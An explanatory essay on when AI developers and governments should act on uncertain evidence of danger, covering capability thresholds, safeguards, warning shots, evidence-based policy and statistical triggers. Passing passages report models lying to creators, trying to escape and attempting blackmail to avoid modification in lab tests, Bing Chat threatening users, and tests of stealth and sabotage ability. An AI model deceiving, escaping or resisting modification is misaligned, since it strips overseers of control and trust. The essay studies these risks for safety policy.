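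Some of the new safeguards were filters that monitor a model's inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related content. They target long chains of instructions that would add to what people could do without AI, and they let through single facts that anyone can look up. The company also applied more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. One control limits how fast data can leave the secure systems. Because the weights are a very large file, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, and the unusual traffic would reveal the theft.

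Anthropic expected a moderate increase in computing costs and warned that the filters would sometimes block legitimate questions. It might remove or adjust the safeguards if further tests cleared Opus 4. Nine months later the evidence was still ambiguous, and Anthropic was promising to keep safeguards at least as strong.

In July 2025, two months after Opus 4, OpenAI faced a more gradual case with ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It applied the safeguards for its "High" level, the threshold of meaningful help to novices, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Earlier models had already been close, and the company reasoned that several steps that each look minor can together bring a model to the threshold. This reasoning suits gradual evidence because no single release has to stand out. Fortune (2025)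 quoted an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without the safeguards.

OpenAI got mixed results from the biology tests, even when it ran several of them on a version of the model trained not to refuse dangerous requests.

| Test | ChatGPT agent's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | No better than earlier models | Above the average human score of 40 percent, as was the older GPT-4o |
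| Correcting errors in laboratory protocols | Best of the models tested | Below the median of 42 percent for scientists with PhDs |
| Obscure practical knowledge | Above 63 percent, a score that beats four in five PhD experts | Below the 80 percent that experts reach by consensus |
| Ten hard questions that depend on searching the literature | 4 correct | An earlier model, o3, averaged 1.5 |

OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with the unrestricted version. They thought it could help graduate students and experienced scientists a great deal and compress days of research into minutes. They also found wrong details that could set back a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars. They worried most about a persistent novice. From these results, two honest reviewers could easily reach opposite conclusions about whether the model "meaningfully"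 helps a novice.

*Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting before it had definitive evidence and recommended the approach to other developers. *ChatGPT Agent*, ailabwatch's review of the published tests, noted that the model performed much like o3, which OpenAI had released without the High designation. That is fair, but it is also what the cumulative argument implies. If small steps add up to a crossing, whichever model receives the designation will look much like its predecessor.

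Google DeepMind shows that a developer can sometimes resolve the doubt. It calls its thresholds critical capability levels and sets an alert threshold below each one. Its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 2025) reported that the model had enough technical knowledge in some weapons scenarios to reach the alert threshold. The company needed more study to tell whether the model had reached the critical capability level, and added safeguards in the meantime.

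By November, further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think had not reached the critical level, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The report also says that when the company cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it labels the model that way and adds matching safeguards. Its next model, Gemini 3 Pro, did not reach even the biology alert threshold, although it beat Deep Think on one set of biology tasks. This was partly because Google DeepMind had revised its framework in between to measure expected harm more directly. It kept the safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution.

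### Early warnings and precursor abilities

An alert threshold works only if it is far enough below the critical level. Google DeepMind defines it as the point at which a model may reach the critical level before the company next runs its tests. The right distance therefore depends on how often the company tests and how fast its models improve. Anthropic's first policy set the buffer at six times the effective computing power, a measure that also counts better algorithms. If a developer tests after every fourfold increase, a model just short of the alert threshold at one test can have at most four times as much effective computing power at the next, which is still inside the sixfold buffer.

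The example assumes that danger grows in step with effective computing power, and nobody has shown that it does. New tools or better prompting can raise a model's abilities without a new training run. Anthropic dropped the number in 2024 because it did not think the science of testing could support a precise buffer.

Another way to get an early warning is to test for precursor abilities, the skills a model must have before it can do something dangerous. Google DeepMind argues that a model could not secretly sabotage its developer's work without basic awareness of its own situation and stealth at the level of the best humans. Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. If this argument is right, low scores are good evidence that a model can't carry out the sabotage. High scores would be much weaker evidence of danger, since a model may have both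 skills and never use them for sabotage. The same is true of quick biology tests, which measure knowledge that Google DeepMind calls "necessary, but not sufficient" to help someone cause harm.

This suggests that precursors should trigger actions that take little effort. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its threshold for models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Its first policy required stricter safeguards for models with this ability. In 2024 the company decided that the ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify those safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint. When a model reaches a checkpoint, the company tests it further and speeds up its preparations.

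Intermediate warning levels are more ambitious. They divide the path to a catastrophe into steps that a developer can measure, for example by how much faster a novice completes a laboratory task with the model or how often an expert has to correct it, and each level has its own safeguards. Thresholds that describe only the end of the path are biased toward the answer "not crossed". To show that a model can take someone all the way to a working weapon, a tester needs evidence about every step, but one doubtful step is enough to argue that it can't. Partial evidence can therefore keep accumulating without changing the answer. Intermediate levels allow the same evidence to trigger safeguards.

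Developers already act between thresholds, but at their own discretion. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 could help with known biological and chemical weapons but fell short of its threshold for novel ones, and it added protections against both. For AI research, its policy says that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with lighter safeguards may be "sensible". Anthropic used to have one, the entry-level researcher threshold. Williams and Freund recount that reaching it obliged the company to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The 2026 policy kept only the higher threshold, which Anthropic and METR later struggled to apply.

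### When no model can be cleared

The main weakness of the reversed burden also appeared at the lower research threshold. By Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found it "increasingly difficult" to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, and had to rely on more subjective assessments than it wanted. It decided to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model, which removed the need to settle the question each time.

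The same thing happened in biology. In August 2025, OpenAI treated GPT-5's main reasoning model as High in almost the same words it had used for ChatGPT agent. Once a developer can't clear any of its new models, the label no longer distinguishes a model that barely raises doubts from one that is truly dangerous. The rule has become a permanent standard, which is good for modest safeguards because the filters stay on and nobody has to win an argument before each release. But when every model is covered, a crossing is no longer a warning, so it can't provide the public evidence that Anthropic once hoped it would.

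Harder tests can restore the distinction for a while. Google DeepMind's models had been above its cyberattack alert line since Gemini 2.5 Pro. The alert stayed on as Deep Think solved 4 of 12 hard hacking challenges and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. On a newer set, Gemini 3 Pro solved none of 13 from start to finish, so the company had grounds to say that the model had still not reached the critical level. The company will need another set when models begin to solve those.

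Treating doubt as a crossing loses information, but a worse problem is that mistaken doubt has more serious consequences at higher levels. If a developer applies ASL-3 safeguards because of a doubt that proves unfounded, it pays for some extra computing and annoys some legitimate users. At the next level, Anthropic thinks safeguards would probably need to withstand well-resourced attackers, with security roughly at the fourth of RAND's five grades. A developer that couldn't provide this would have to stop, perhaps for years, because it couldn't show that its model lacked a dangerous capability. That would give it a strong motive to conclude that the doubt was resolved. Reversing the burden of proof therefore removes the reward for poor testing but, when the stakes are high enough, rewards overconfidence in the results.

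One answer is to require stronger evidence for more drastic actions. Doubt would be enough to trigger filters, extra tests and outside review. A long pause would need stronger evidence, and somebody other than the developer would have to judge it. This gives up some protection against the worst outcomes, where caution is most justified, so the outside judge matters most for the most drastic actions. A time limit would also help. If the developer had to publish a new assessment within some months of adding precautionary safeguards, as Google DeepMind did for Deep Think, the precautionary label would keep some of its meaning.

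### What would change minds

Mowshowitz has said he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic pauses for an extended period even though doing so seriously hurts the company. A smaller sign of restraint would be Anthropic changing its plans after an outside reviewer rejects one of its safety arguments. Evidence against restraint would be Anthropic acknowledging high risk in a Risk Report and still releasing on schedule. If that happened more than once, it would be hard to argue that published judgment restrains anything.

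Anthropic argues for flexibility because tests cannot settle the question and it cannot afford the safeguards alone. Laboratory trials that finish before the next model arrives would weaken the first reason. The most important evidence on the second would come from competitors, because Anthropic has promised to match them if they can all make strong arguments for safety. Cheaper defences against theft, or government help with them, would also remove much of the reason for dropping fixed commitments.

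The argument for reversing the burden would be weaker if developers went several generations without clearing a model, or if trials with the filters switched off kept finding that novices gain nothing. If novices gain nothing, the safeguards would be blocking legitimate research for no benefit. More cases like Deep Think would strengthen the argument, particularly if the developer published enough of its analysis for outsiders to check that the doubt had been resolved.

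## Act before the evidence is clear, or wait until it is

Anthropic's published judgment and the reversed burden of proof both leave the decision until a developer has test results to interpret. Some people think companies and governments should act now, without waiting for such results, because a clear sign of danger will not come in time. Others think costly restrictions need firmer evidence than anyone yet has, because early rules can target the wrong danger.

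### Smoke without an alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued for acting before the evidence is clear. He was answering people who wanted to put off safety research until artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can, was closer.

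His argument starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room through a vent. Of the students sitting alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. When a student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, only 10 percent did. When three ordinary students sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, even after the smoke made them cough. The usual explanation is *pluralistic ignorance*. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each person acts calm while checking how the others react, and takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

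In Yudkowsky's account, a fire alarm breaks this deadlock even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody risks looking foolish by leaving. He infers that people who hesitate at the smoke believe they doubt the fire when they are really afraid of embarrassment. He asks people who feel too uncertain to act on AGI to imagine that everyone on Earth put the chance of AGI within some number of years at 50 percent and agreed on what to do at those odds. If acting would then feel easy, they were held back by a lack of agreement rather than a lack of information.

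Yudkowsky expected AI to give many warning signs but no clear alarm. Experts often misjudge a breakthrough even when they are about to make it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. People can also explain an achievement away afterwards. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned something about AI, but also that chess was easier for a machine than they had thought. At one conference, a panel of prominent AI researchers mostly agreed that AGI was far off. Yudkowsky asked them for the least impressive feat they were confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

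Yudkowsky's examples leave out the breakthroughs that experts saw coming and the predicted ones that never arrived, so he shows that experts can miss breakthroughs but not how often they do. His claim that the signs would stay arguable has held up well. In 2026 METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and still could not be certain whether progress had doubled. His claim that people would stay too embarrassed to voice alarm has held up less well. By September 2026, VandeHei and Allen (2026) were describing "rapidly spreading AI fears" in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*.

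The argument also supports starting research, as Yudkowsky wanted in 2017, better than it supports a long pause, because research begun too early wastes little and a long pause could waste a great deal. Someone who accepts that no clear warning will come still has to show that the danger is likely enough to justify a pause.

### Warnings that people shrugged off

By 2025 Yudkowsky was asking for a halt to frontier AI development in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Nate Soares. In *Will there be warning shots?*, from the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) recall that around 2010 people sometimes argued that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models have since done both in laboratory tests, and some have attempted blackmail to avoid modification. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the response as "a collective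 shrug".

They think this happened partly because each sign first appeared in its least worrying form. The models tried to escape only some of the time, in contrived scenarios, and perhaps they were only playing a role. Developers also have a reason to play down such results, even to themselves, so experts never agree on what any one result means. By the time a model tries a little harder to escape, such attempts are no longer news. Yudkowsky and Soares add that danger may not grow in proportion to ability, because an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. AI may never be alarming to everyone while it is still too weak to do serious harm.

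Some of the dismissals may have been reasonable, though. A model that tries to escape from a test designed to tempt it is weaker evidence of danger than one that tries unprompted. Yudkowsky and Soares do establish that people can say in advance that a sign would alarm them and then find reasons not to be alarmed when it appears.

One proposed remedy is the *retroactive if-then commitment*, under which AI companies would act as though they had written if-then commitments in 2020. A cautious person then might have promised to pause if an AI seemed to deceive its makers or pretended to share their aims. Supporters argue that models have now done these things or come close, so companies should pause at least until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the companies have put them in place. They count near misses because they think a company should stop when a system looks potentially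 dangerous, not only when it is definitely dangerous.

Imagining the rule people would have set in 2020 is appealing because nobody then had a finished model to protect. But people who write these rules today know what models have done since, and can choose signs that have already appeared. They also assume that a sensible author would have kept to the rule. Anthropic relaxed its own 2023 rule on self-copying models after only a year. That may have been honest learning or a convenient change of mind, and we can't tell which from a commitment invented in hindsight. Predictions published at the time would be a fairer test.

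### Alarms are things people build

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, agreed with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but argues that alarms of the kind he describes hardly exist, even for fires (Grace 2021). In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm rang while smoke came in. A person sitting alone got up to investigate, but people sitting among actors stayed where they were. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for somebody to tell them what to do.

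Grace thinks people usually escape danger through a slower process. One person asks whether anyone can smell something, another agrees, a third goes to look, and concern builds or fades as the group learns more. She says concern about climate change and early genetic engineering, among other risks, grew this way from ambiguous evidence. A few scientists were already worried about the ozone layer and investigating when the US National Academy of Sciences backed their hypothesis in 1976. National bans on the chemicals responsible seem to have followed.

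On this view, the fear of embarrassment slows people down but doesn't paralyse them. They should correct for it and keep reading the evidence, rather than act at once on the grounds that no alarm will come. Grace admits that the slow process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge" of AI. Her examples are also mostly cases where people did eventually worry, so they are weak evidence about dangers that everyone overlooked. Her disagreement with Yudkowsky is ultimately about whether concern can build quickly enough. Concern about the ozone layer had years to build, and if the pace of AI progress really has doubled, concern about AI has less time.

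A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms*, the LessWrong version of Grace's essay, replied that both writers could be right. Alarms may seldom arise on their own, and that may be bad, because it leaves people without a way to make the danger common knowledge. Setting up such a mechanism takes resources, so nobody should expect one unless someone has provided them.

Grace's essay argues that fire alarms work largely through authority. Somebody decided long ago that everyone must leave when the bell rings, and didn't look frightened in doing so because there was no smoke in the room. People who leave are following a rule, so they don't have to defend their own judgment. An AI trigger could work in the same way, so the lack of a natural alarm is a reason to build one. But nobody can yet detect the dangers of AI as well as a smoke detector detects smoke.

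### The case for firmer evidence

Many people hold the opposite view. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have made large developers write and follow safety plans, arguing that regulation must rest on evidence and science. The same year, seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford wrote that the risks behind any "highly committal" policy should meet a "high evidentiary standard". In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collect and criticize these and similar statements, but warn against treating the people who made them as a single camp.

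Supporters of evidence-based policy want regulators to look at *marginal risk*, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. If a model only repeats what a search would find, restricting it protects nobody. Supporters also separate harms by how well researchers have documented them. AI already contributes to scams, fake intimate images and privacy violations. The evidence is partial for large job losses, AI-assisted biological attacks and loss of control over AI, and experts' predictions about them differ widely. A rule against one of these less certain harms might prevent nothing, or might use up political support that a better-founded rule needed.

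Supporters of waiting still want governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect outside researchers who probe models for weaknesses. They favour defences that help whether or not an attacker uses AI, such as checking the suppliers of biological materials, which would hinder anyone trying to make a weapon. They also endorse if-then rules like those governments use in disaster and economic policy.

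Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, treated that last point as a test of sincerity. The most direct evidence of catastrophic risk would be a catastrophe, which nobody wants, so people who ask for evidence should say what evidence would persuade them and what action should follow. The newsletter's writer suspected that people who refuse to do so want no regulation. As a middle course, the writer preferred laws that require companies to make and keep if-then commitments but don't yet dictate what the commitments contain.

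Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the most developed recent version of the cautious view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They regard advanced AI as transformative, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast it transforms society. They want a wide range of defences centred on resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Making AI systems behave well is only one of these defences. Two of the three made a similar case in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

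If advances in AI reach the world slowly, through firms, schools and public agencies, regulators would see harm while it was still small, and waiting would be less dangerous than it looks. This argument is more convincing for jobs than for weapons. An employer has to reorganise its work before AI can replace staff, but a person who wants to release a pathogen needs only a few abilities and no institution's cooperation. The best reply to this objection is resilience, because vaccines, secure software and better monitoring can limit the damage from an attack without anyone having to predict which model would make it possible. But these measures take years to put in place, so they also call for early spending on dangers that nobody has yet demonstrated.

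### Who holds the evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that policy can change how much evidence there is, which changes the evidence dilemma described in the International AI Safety Report. Evidence is scarce partly because the companies that have it do not share it, and a policy of waiting gives them little reason to start.

Their example is Bing Chat, which Microsoft launched in February 2023 and which sometimes turned hostile and threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the technical and management decisions behind it, although other developers could have learned from one. Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers, because a court may later read the documents. Casper and colleagues add that researchers study what is easy to measure, that AI companies fund much of the research, and that a record without accidents can mislead. The space shuttle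 *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth.

Casper and colleagues then divide regulation into two kinds. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with their systems, much as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. *Process* rules govern how developers go about their work, as a labelling requirement does for food companies. Lack of evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule at once, because the rule produces the missing information and, if it proves unnecessary, has mainly created some paperwork. Casper and colleagues list fifteen process measures, including registration of models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine, while Britain and the United States had one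 each, a government AI institute. California has since written some of the others into Senate Bill 53.

Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the seventeen researchers behind the 2024 statement had ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose. It should have disclosed them, though the ties don't make the argument wrong. Supporters of evidence-based policy accept that tobacco and fossil fuel companies once used calls for more research to delay regulation, and most of the measures these supporters now recommend are process rules. The two sides therefore agree on more than their slogans suggest, but they still disagree about whether to impose a substantive rule, such as a pause or a ban on release, while the evidence is ambiguous.

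Disclosure also has risks. If Anthropic was right that the evidence it redacted from METR's study could help other developers speed up, publishing that evidence could have increased the danger it described. Giving regulators or outside evaluators confidential access would avoid this, but the public would then have to trust their judgment of evidence it could not see.

### What a warning shot has to do

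Many people on both sides expect an event to settle the matter. In AI policy, a *warning shot* is an event that reveals a danger, usually by causing harm short of catastrophe, while there is still time to prevent something worse. It has to meet demanding conditions to prompt useful action.

| Condition | What it requires | How an event can fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | AI could really cause it | A superintelligent AI would be unlikely to bungle an escape and reveal itself |
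| Timely | Governments can still respond | A severe pandemic overwhelms governments while AI development continues |
| Visceral | People feel the effects or can picture them | A cyberattack cuts off power for a few hours in a distant country |
| Sudden | The harm comes in a short burst | Armed robots spread from one use to the next, and no single step stands out |
| Surprising | It contradicts what people expected | Experts have predicted AI-assisted hacking for years |
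| Traceable to AI | People accept that AI played a real part | A virus carries no sign that AI helped to design it |
| A reason for restraint | People want less AI development, not more | Victims demand better AI to defend themselves |

Two cyberattacks that did not depend on AI illustrate the third condition. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security profession remember it. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the southeastern United States. They never touched the controls, but the company shut the pipeline down and drivers queued for petrol. The second attack was technically less impressive but had far more political effect, because it disrupted ordinary life.

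Even an event that meets the first six conditions can divide people if it has more than one explanation, because people interpret an ambiguous event through the theory they already held. Suppose a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine AI companies replying that the real danger was always the wrong people using AI, and that they must hurry to build AI that can defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies could argue that a more intelligent model would have noticed the trick. Someone who already feared superintelligence would see the same event as a reason to stop.

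Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, and colleagues brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. The sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 0.1 percent. They would have raised it only to 0.25 percent if a series of AI incidents killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage, and to 1 percent if evaluators found that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. They may have been stubborn, but they may also have expected society to respond to the incidents, in which case a disaster need not make a later catastrophe much more likely. The evaluators' finding would have moved them more, perhaps because it would bear directly on whether AI could escape control.

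Covid-19 is a discouraging precedent, because scientists have not settled whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance that it did should have led governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, but in August 2025 such research continued largely unhindered around the world. The dispute over the origin may even have made a ban harder by turning it into a partisan issue. They also cite the September 11 attacks, after which the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks. Some officials had already wanted to overthrow it, and the attacks gave them the opportunity. A shock tends to help people who already have a plan, even if the plan does not address the shock.

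Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people should act now rather than wait for a shock, though they also want governments to have a response ready in case one comes. Less pessimistic writers think useful warnings have become more likely, because developers replace their models often and a model that expected replacement might act early and clumsily. Models' abilities are also uneven, so one that was good at deception might fail at some other step and expose itself. These writers want people to decide beforehand how to interpret such an event. One suggestion is to ask sceptical politicians or military officers what demonstration would convince them, get their agreement, and only then run the demonstration. That would turn a warning shot into something close to a trigger, with a threshold that both sides had accepted before they knew the result.

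### Where the views part

Published judgment, the reversed burden of proof, early action and waiting all depend on guesses about how people and institutions behave. At least five of these are partly questions of fact:

- What does a false alarm cost, compared with a danger that people discover late? People who would act early think a missed catastrophe could be irreversible. People who would wait think the damage from needless rules is more certain, and that such rules are hard to remove.
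- Do repeated warnings lose their force? Yudkowsky and Soares expect each new warning to seem like old news, while Grace expects concern to accumulate. A developer that treats every new model as over the line is relying on Grace's version.
- Do people notice change that comes in small steps? Waiting is a reasonable policy only if somebody will recognise the moment to stop waiting.
- Do decision-makers reinterpret an indicator as it nears its threshold? Anthropic's system is the most exposed to this, because the company interprets its own evidence. But a developer that can escape safeguards by clearing a doubtful model has the same temptation.
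- Can a measure that is easy to read, such as the computing power used to train a model, replace one that is hard to read? If it can, governments could act early without first agreeing on what the tests mean, although they might restrict the wrong models.

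## What false alarms and late detection cost

Any trigger tied to a noisy indicator will sometimes be wrong. It can fire when there is no danger (a *false alarm*) or fail to fire before the danger arrives (a *miss*). The trigger can still be useful, because its writers can decide beforehand which mistake they would rather risk. That choice can move the date of action by more than a year, but AI companies seldom write it down.

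### When acting is worth the cost

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for decisions of this kind, the *cost-loss rule*. Suppose that protection against a danger costs C, and that the danger causes a loss of L if it arrives and nobody has prepared. Protection costs C every time. Doing nothing costs L with probability p, or pL on average. So it pays to act when pL is greater than C, which means when

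p > C/L

If protection costs 1 and the loss would be 50, people should act once the probability of danger passes 2 percent. At 2 percent, 49 of every 50 alarms will be false on average, but the rule is still working properly because 50 rounds of protection cost as much as the one loss they prevent. Many false alarms therefore don't prove that a trigger is badly set, provided people respond to the fiftieth alarm as they did to the first.

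The rule assumes that protection works completely. If protection prevented only half the loss, the threshold would double to 4 percent. The rule also assumes that the same people bear the cost of protection and the loss from a catastrophe. But a developer that delays a model bears most of the cost of the delay, while a catastrophe would fall mainly on others. If the developer counted only 5 of the 50 as its own loss, it would wait until the danger was 20 percent likely.

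The rule also ignores the option of waiting for more evidence. Suppose the danger is 10 percent likely, five times the threshold for acting, but a test due next quarter will show whether it is real. Acting now means a loss of 1. Waiting means an expected loss of only 0.1 if the danger can't strike before the result, because there is a 90 percent chance that no action will be needed. Waiting is worse only if a real danger would have more than about an 18 percent chance of striking before the result. This is the best argument for waiting, but it depends on the test finishing in time, and Anthropic's laboratory trial on biological risk did not finish in time.

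People also disagree about the numbers that go into the rule. The sceptics in Tetlock's study put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 0.1 percent, so they should accept a precaution only if the loss from a catastrophe is more than a thousand times the cost of the precaution. Someone who regards extinction as an almost unlimited loss has a threshold close to zero, and should accept nearly any precaution, however low the probability. The rule doesn't settle who is right, but it shows that they may differ about L as much as about p.

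### Twenty months between two burdens of proof

An invented example shows how noise affects timing. A company's pace of progress, relative to its old pace, starts at 1.0 and rises by 0.2 every quarter, so it reaches a threshold of 2 after five quarters. Nobody can observe the true ratio. Evaluators publish one reading a quarter with a standard error of 0.4, so about two-thirds of readings fall within 0.4 of the truth. These readings are slightly noisier than the estimate behind METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

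The company could adopt any of three rules. Under "act unless ruled out", it acts when the reading reaches 1.34, where it can no longer exclude a ratio of 2 with 95 percent confidence. Under "act on the central estimate", it acts when the reading reaches 2. Under "act when shown", it acts when the reading reaches 2.66, where it can exclude a ratio below 2 with 95 percent confidence. The first and last thresholds are about 0.66 away from 2 because one-sided 95 percent confidence allows for an error of 1.645 × 0.4.

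| Rule | Fires at a reading of | Quarter when the true ratio gets there | Average quarter of first firing | Chance of a false alarm within two years if the ratio stays at 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act unless ruled out | 1.34 | 1.7 | 1.6 | Over 99 percent |
| Act on the central estimate | 2.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 43 percent |
| Act when shown | 2.66 | 8.3 | 7.8 | Under 1 percent |

The strictest and loosest rules are 6.6 quarters (about 20 months) apart, even though the company, data and threshold are the same. Anthropic's clause doesn't specify a level of confidence, and in this example that omission alone accounts for the 20-month difference.

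A trigger tends to first fire a little earlier than the true ratio would suggest, because each new reading is another chance to overestimate it. Under the central-estimate rule, there is a 47 percent chance that some reading reaches 2 before the true ratio does. Under "act unless ruled out", there is a 20 percent chance of firing on the first reading, when nothing has changed.

Averaging the last four readings reduces the error but delays detection. If the errors are independent, the average has an error of 0.2, half that of a single reading, and the gap between the strictest and loosest rules shrinks to about 10 months. But the average includes older, lower values, so it is 0.3 too low while the ratio is rising, and the central estimate does not reach 2 until quarter 6.5, four and a half months late. The evaluators could instead fit a straight line through the four readings and use its latest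 value. This removes the lag, but the error is 0.33, only slightly better than the 0.4 of a single reading.

The cost-loss rule is one way to choose among the three. For someone with no prior opinion about the ratio, they amount to acting when there is a 5, 50 or 95 percent chance that it has passed 2. If passing 2 were itself the disaster, "act when shown" would make sense only if protection cost 95 percent as much as the disaster, which almost nobody believes about a catastrophe. But a doubled pace is only a warning. If one doubling in ten leads to disaster and the loss is again 50 times the cost, the company should act once a crossing is 20 percent likely, which corresponds to a reading of about 1.66, in quarter 3.3. This answer depends on the one-in-ten guess, for which nobody has data.

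How much a late alarm matters depends on how long the response takes. If new security takes a year to build, a company that acts on the central estimate in quarter 5 has its protection in quarter 9. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published days after METR's assessment of Anthropic, forecasts that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Before the assessment, even the group member who expected the fastest progress had given this only a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. If the new forecast is right, 20 months is longer than the time left. The group's change of mind also illustrates how far one noisy estimate can move people who have no fixed rule for responding to it.

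### Adding up small deviations

A company that looks at one reading at a time throws away information. Five readings in a row that are all somewhat high say more than any one of them. Abraham Wald published a method for using them together in 1945, the *sequential test*. It compares two hypotheses, for instance that the ratio is still 1.0 and that it has risen to 1.4. Each reading x earns a score

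z = log(probability of x if the ratio is 1.4 ÷ probability of x if the ratio is 1.0)

which is positive if the reading fits the higher ratio better. The evaluators add up the scores and stop when the total passes one of two limits:

- above log((1 − β)/α), they conclude that the ratio has risen
- below log(β/(1 − α)), they conclude that it hasn't

If the total is between the limits, they take another reading. α is the chance of a false alarm they will accept, and β is the chance of a miss they will accept. With a standard error of 0.4 and both chances at 5 percent, each reading x adds 2.5 × (x − 1.2) to the total, and the limits are about +2.9 and −2.9. A test with the number of readings fixed in advance would need 11 for the same reliability. Wald's test needs six or seven on average, because clear cases end early.

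Wald's test assumes that one of the two hypotheses has been true all along. An AI company is more likely to start out safe and change later, and by then a long run of low readings would have pushed the total far down. E. S. Page's *cumulative sum*, published in 1954, solves this by never letting the total fall below zero:

S(n) = max(0, S(n − 1) + x(n) − k)

Here S(n) is the total after the nth reading, x(n) is that reading, and k is a reference value halfway between the normal level and the level worth detecting. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a limit, h. Suppose k and h are both 1.2 and the readings are 1.1, 1.5, 1.3, 1.7 and 1.6. The total goes 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.3, so the alarm sounds on the fifth reading, although no reading came close to 2.

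With these settings and a ratio that stays at 1.0, a false alarm comes on average once in about 118 readings, or about every thirty years of quarterly measurement. If the ratio moves to 1.4 and stays there, the alarm comes after about six readings. A company that waited for a single reading of 2.0 would need about fifteen. Raising h to 1.6 makes false alarms almost three times rarer, but the alarm then takes about eight readings. A company choosing h therefore has to weigh delay against false alarms, and it can calculate both before it sees any data.

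The cumulative sum detects a lasting departure from 1.0 but does not by itself establish that the ratio has passed 2, so it suits early, modest responses such as extra testing better than a pause. It also adds up measurement errors along with real changes. If every reading were 0.2 too high because of a flaw in the scale, the average time to a false alarm would fall from 118 readings to about 17. The method therefore needs errors that vary from one reading to the next and a baseline that people trust.

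### Triggers for a rising sea

Coastal planners have worked on the same problem for years. The sea rises by millimetres a year while storms and tides move it by metres, and building a sea wall or relocating a town takes decades. Planners therefore start planning at a *signal* and begin the work at a later *trigger*, which is set early enough for them to finish before the harm occurs.

Stephens, Bell and Lawrence (2018), in *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea-level rise*, designed a trigger system for six places in New Zealand. Communities tend to act after an extreme flood, but extreme floods are rare and come at random, so they make poor indicators. An early cluster can cause a premature alarm, and a decade without extreme floods can hide the danger. Average sea level is also a poor indicator over any ten-year period, because El Niño and a slower Pacific cycle raise and lower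 it. Stephens and colleagues therefore count small floods, which, as the sea rises, become more frequent before large ones do.

| Stage | Flood height that occurs five times in ten years | Median start of that decade |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | One with an 18 percent chance in any year today | 2030 |
| Trigger | One with a 5 percent chance in any year today | 2043 |
| Unacceptable harm | One with a 1 percent chance in any year today | 2054 |

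The planners are about 80 percent confident that the signal will come before the harm, but only 50 percent confident that the trigger will. A more sensitive trigger might fire several decades too soon. Stephens and colleagues found it difficult to choose a trigger that is sure to fire in time without risking firing that early. They suggest adding social and economic signs, such as insurers refusing to cover houses.

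The settings used in New Zealand also did not suit other coasts. On the tidal coasts of Zanzibar and Cabo San Lucas in Mexico, the New Zealand signals are already occurring, which leaves little time to plan. At Galveston in Texas and Cuxhaven in Germany, where storms cause most of the flooding, the level of harm used in New Zealand is unlikely to occur before 2200, although smaller changes there could do great damage. An AI threshold copied from one company to another may have the same problem, since the same measured speed-up could mean different things in companies with different baselines.

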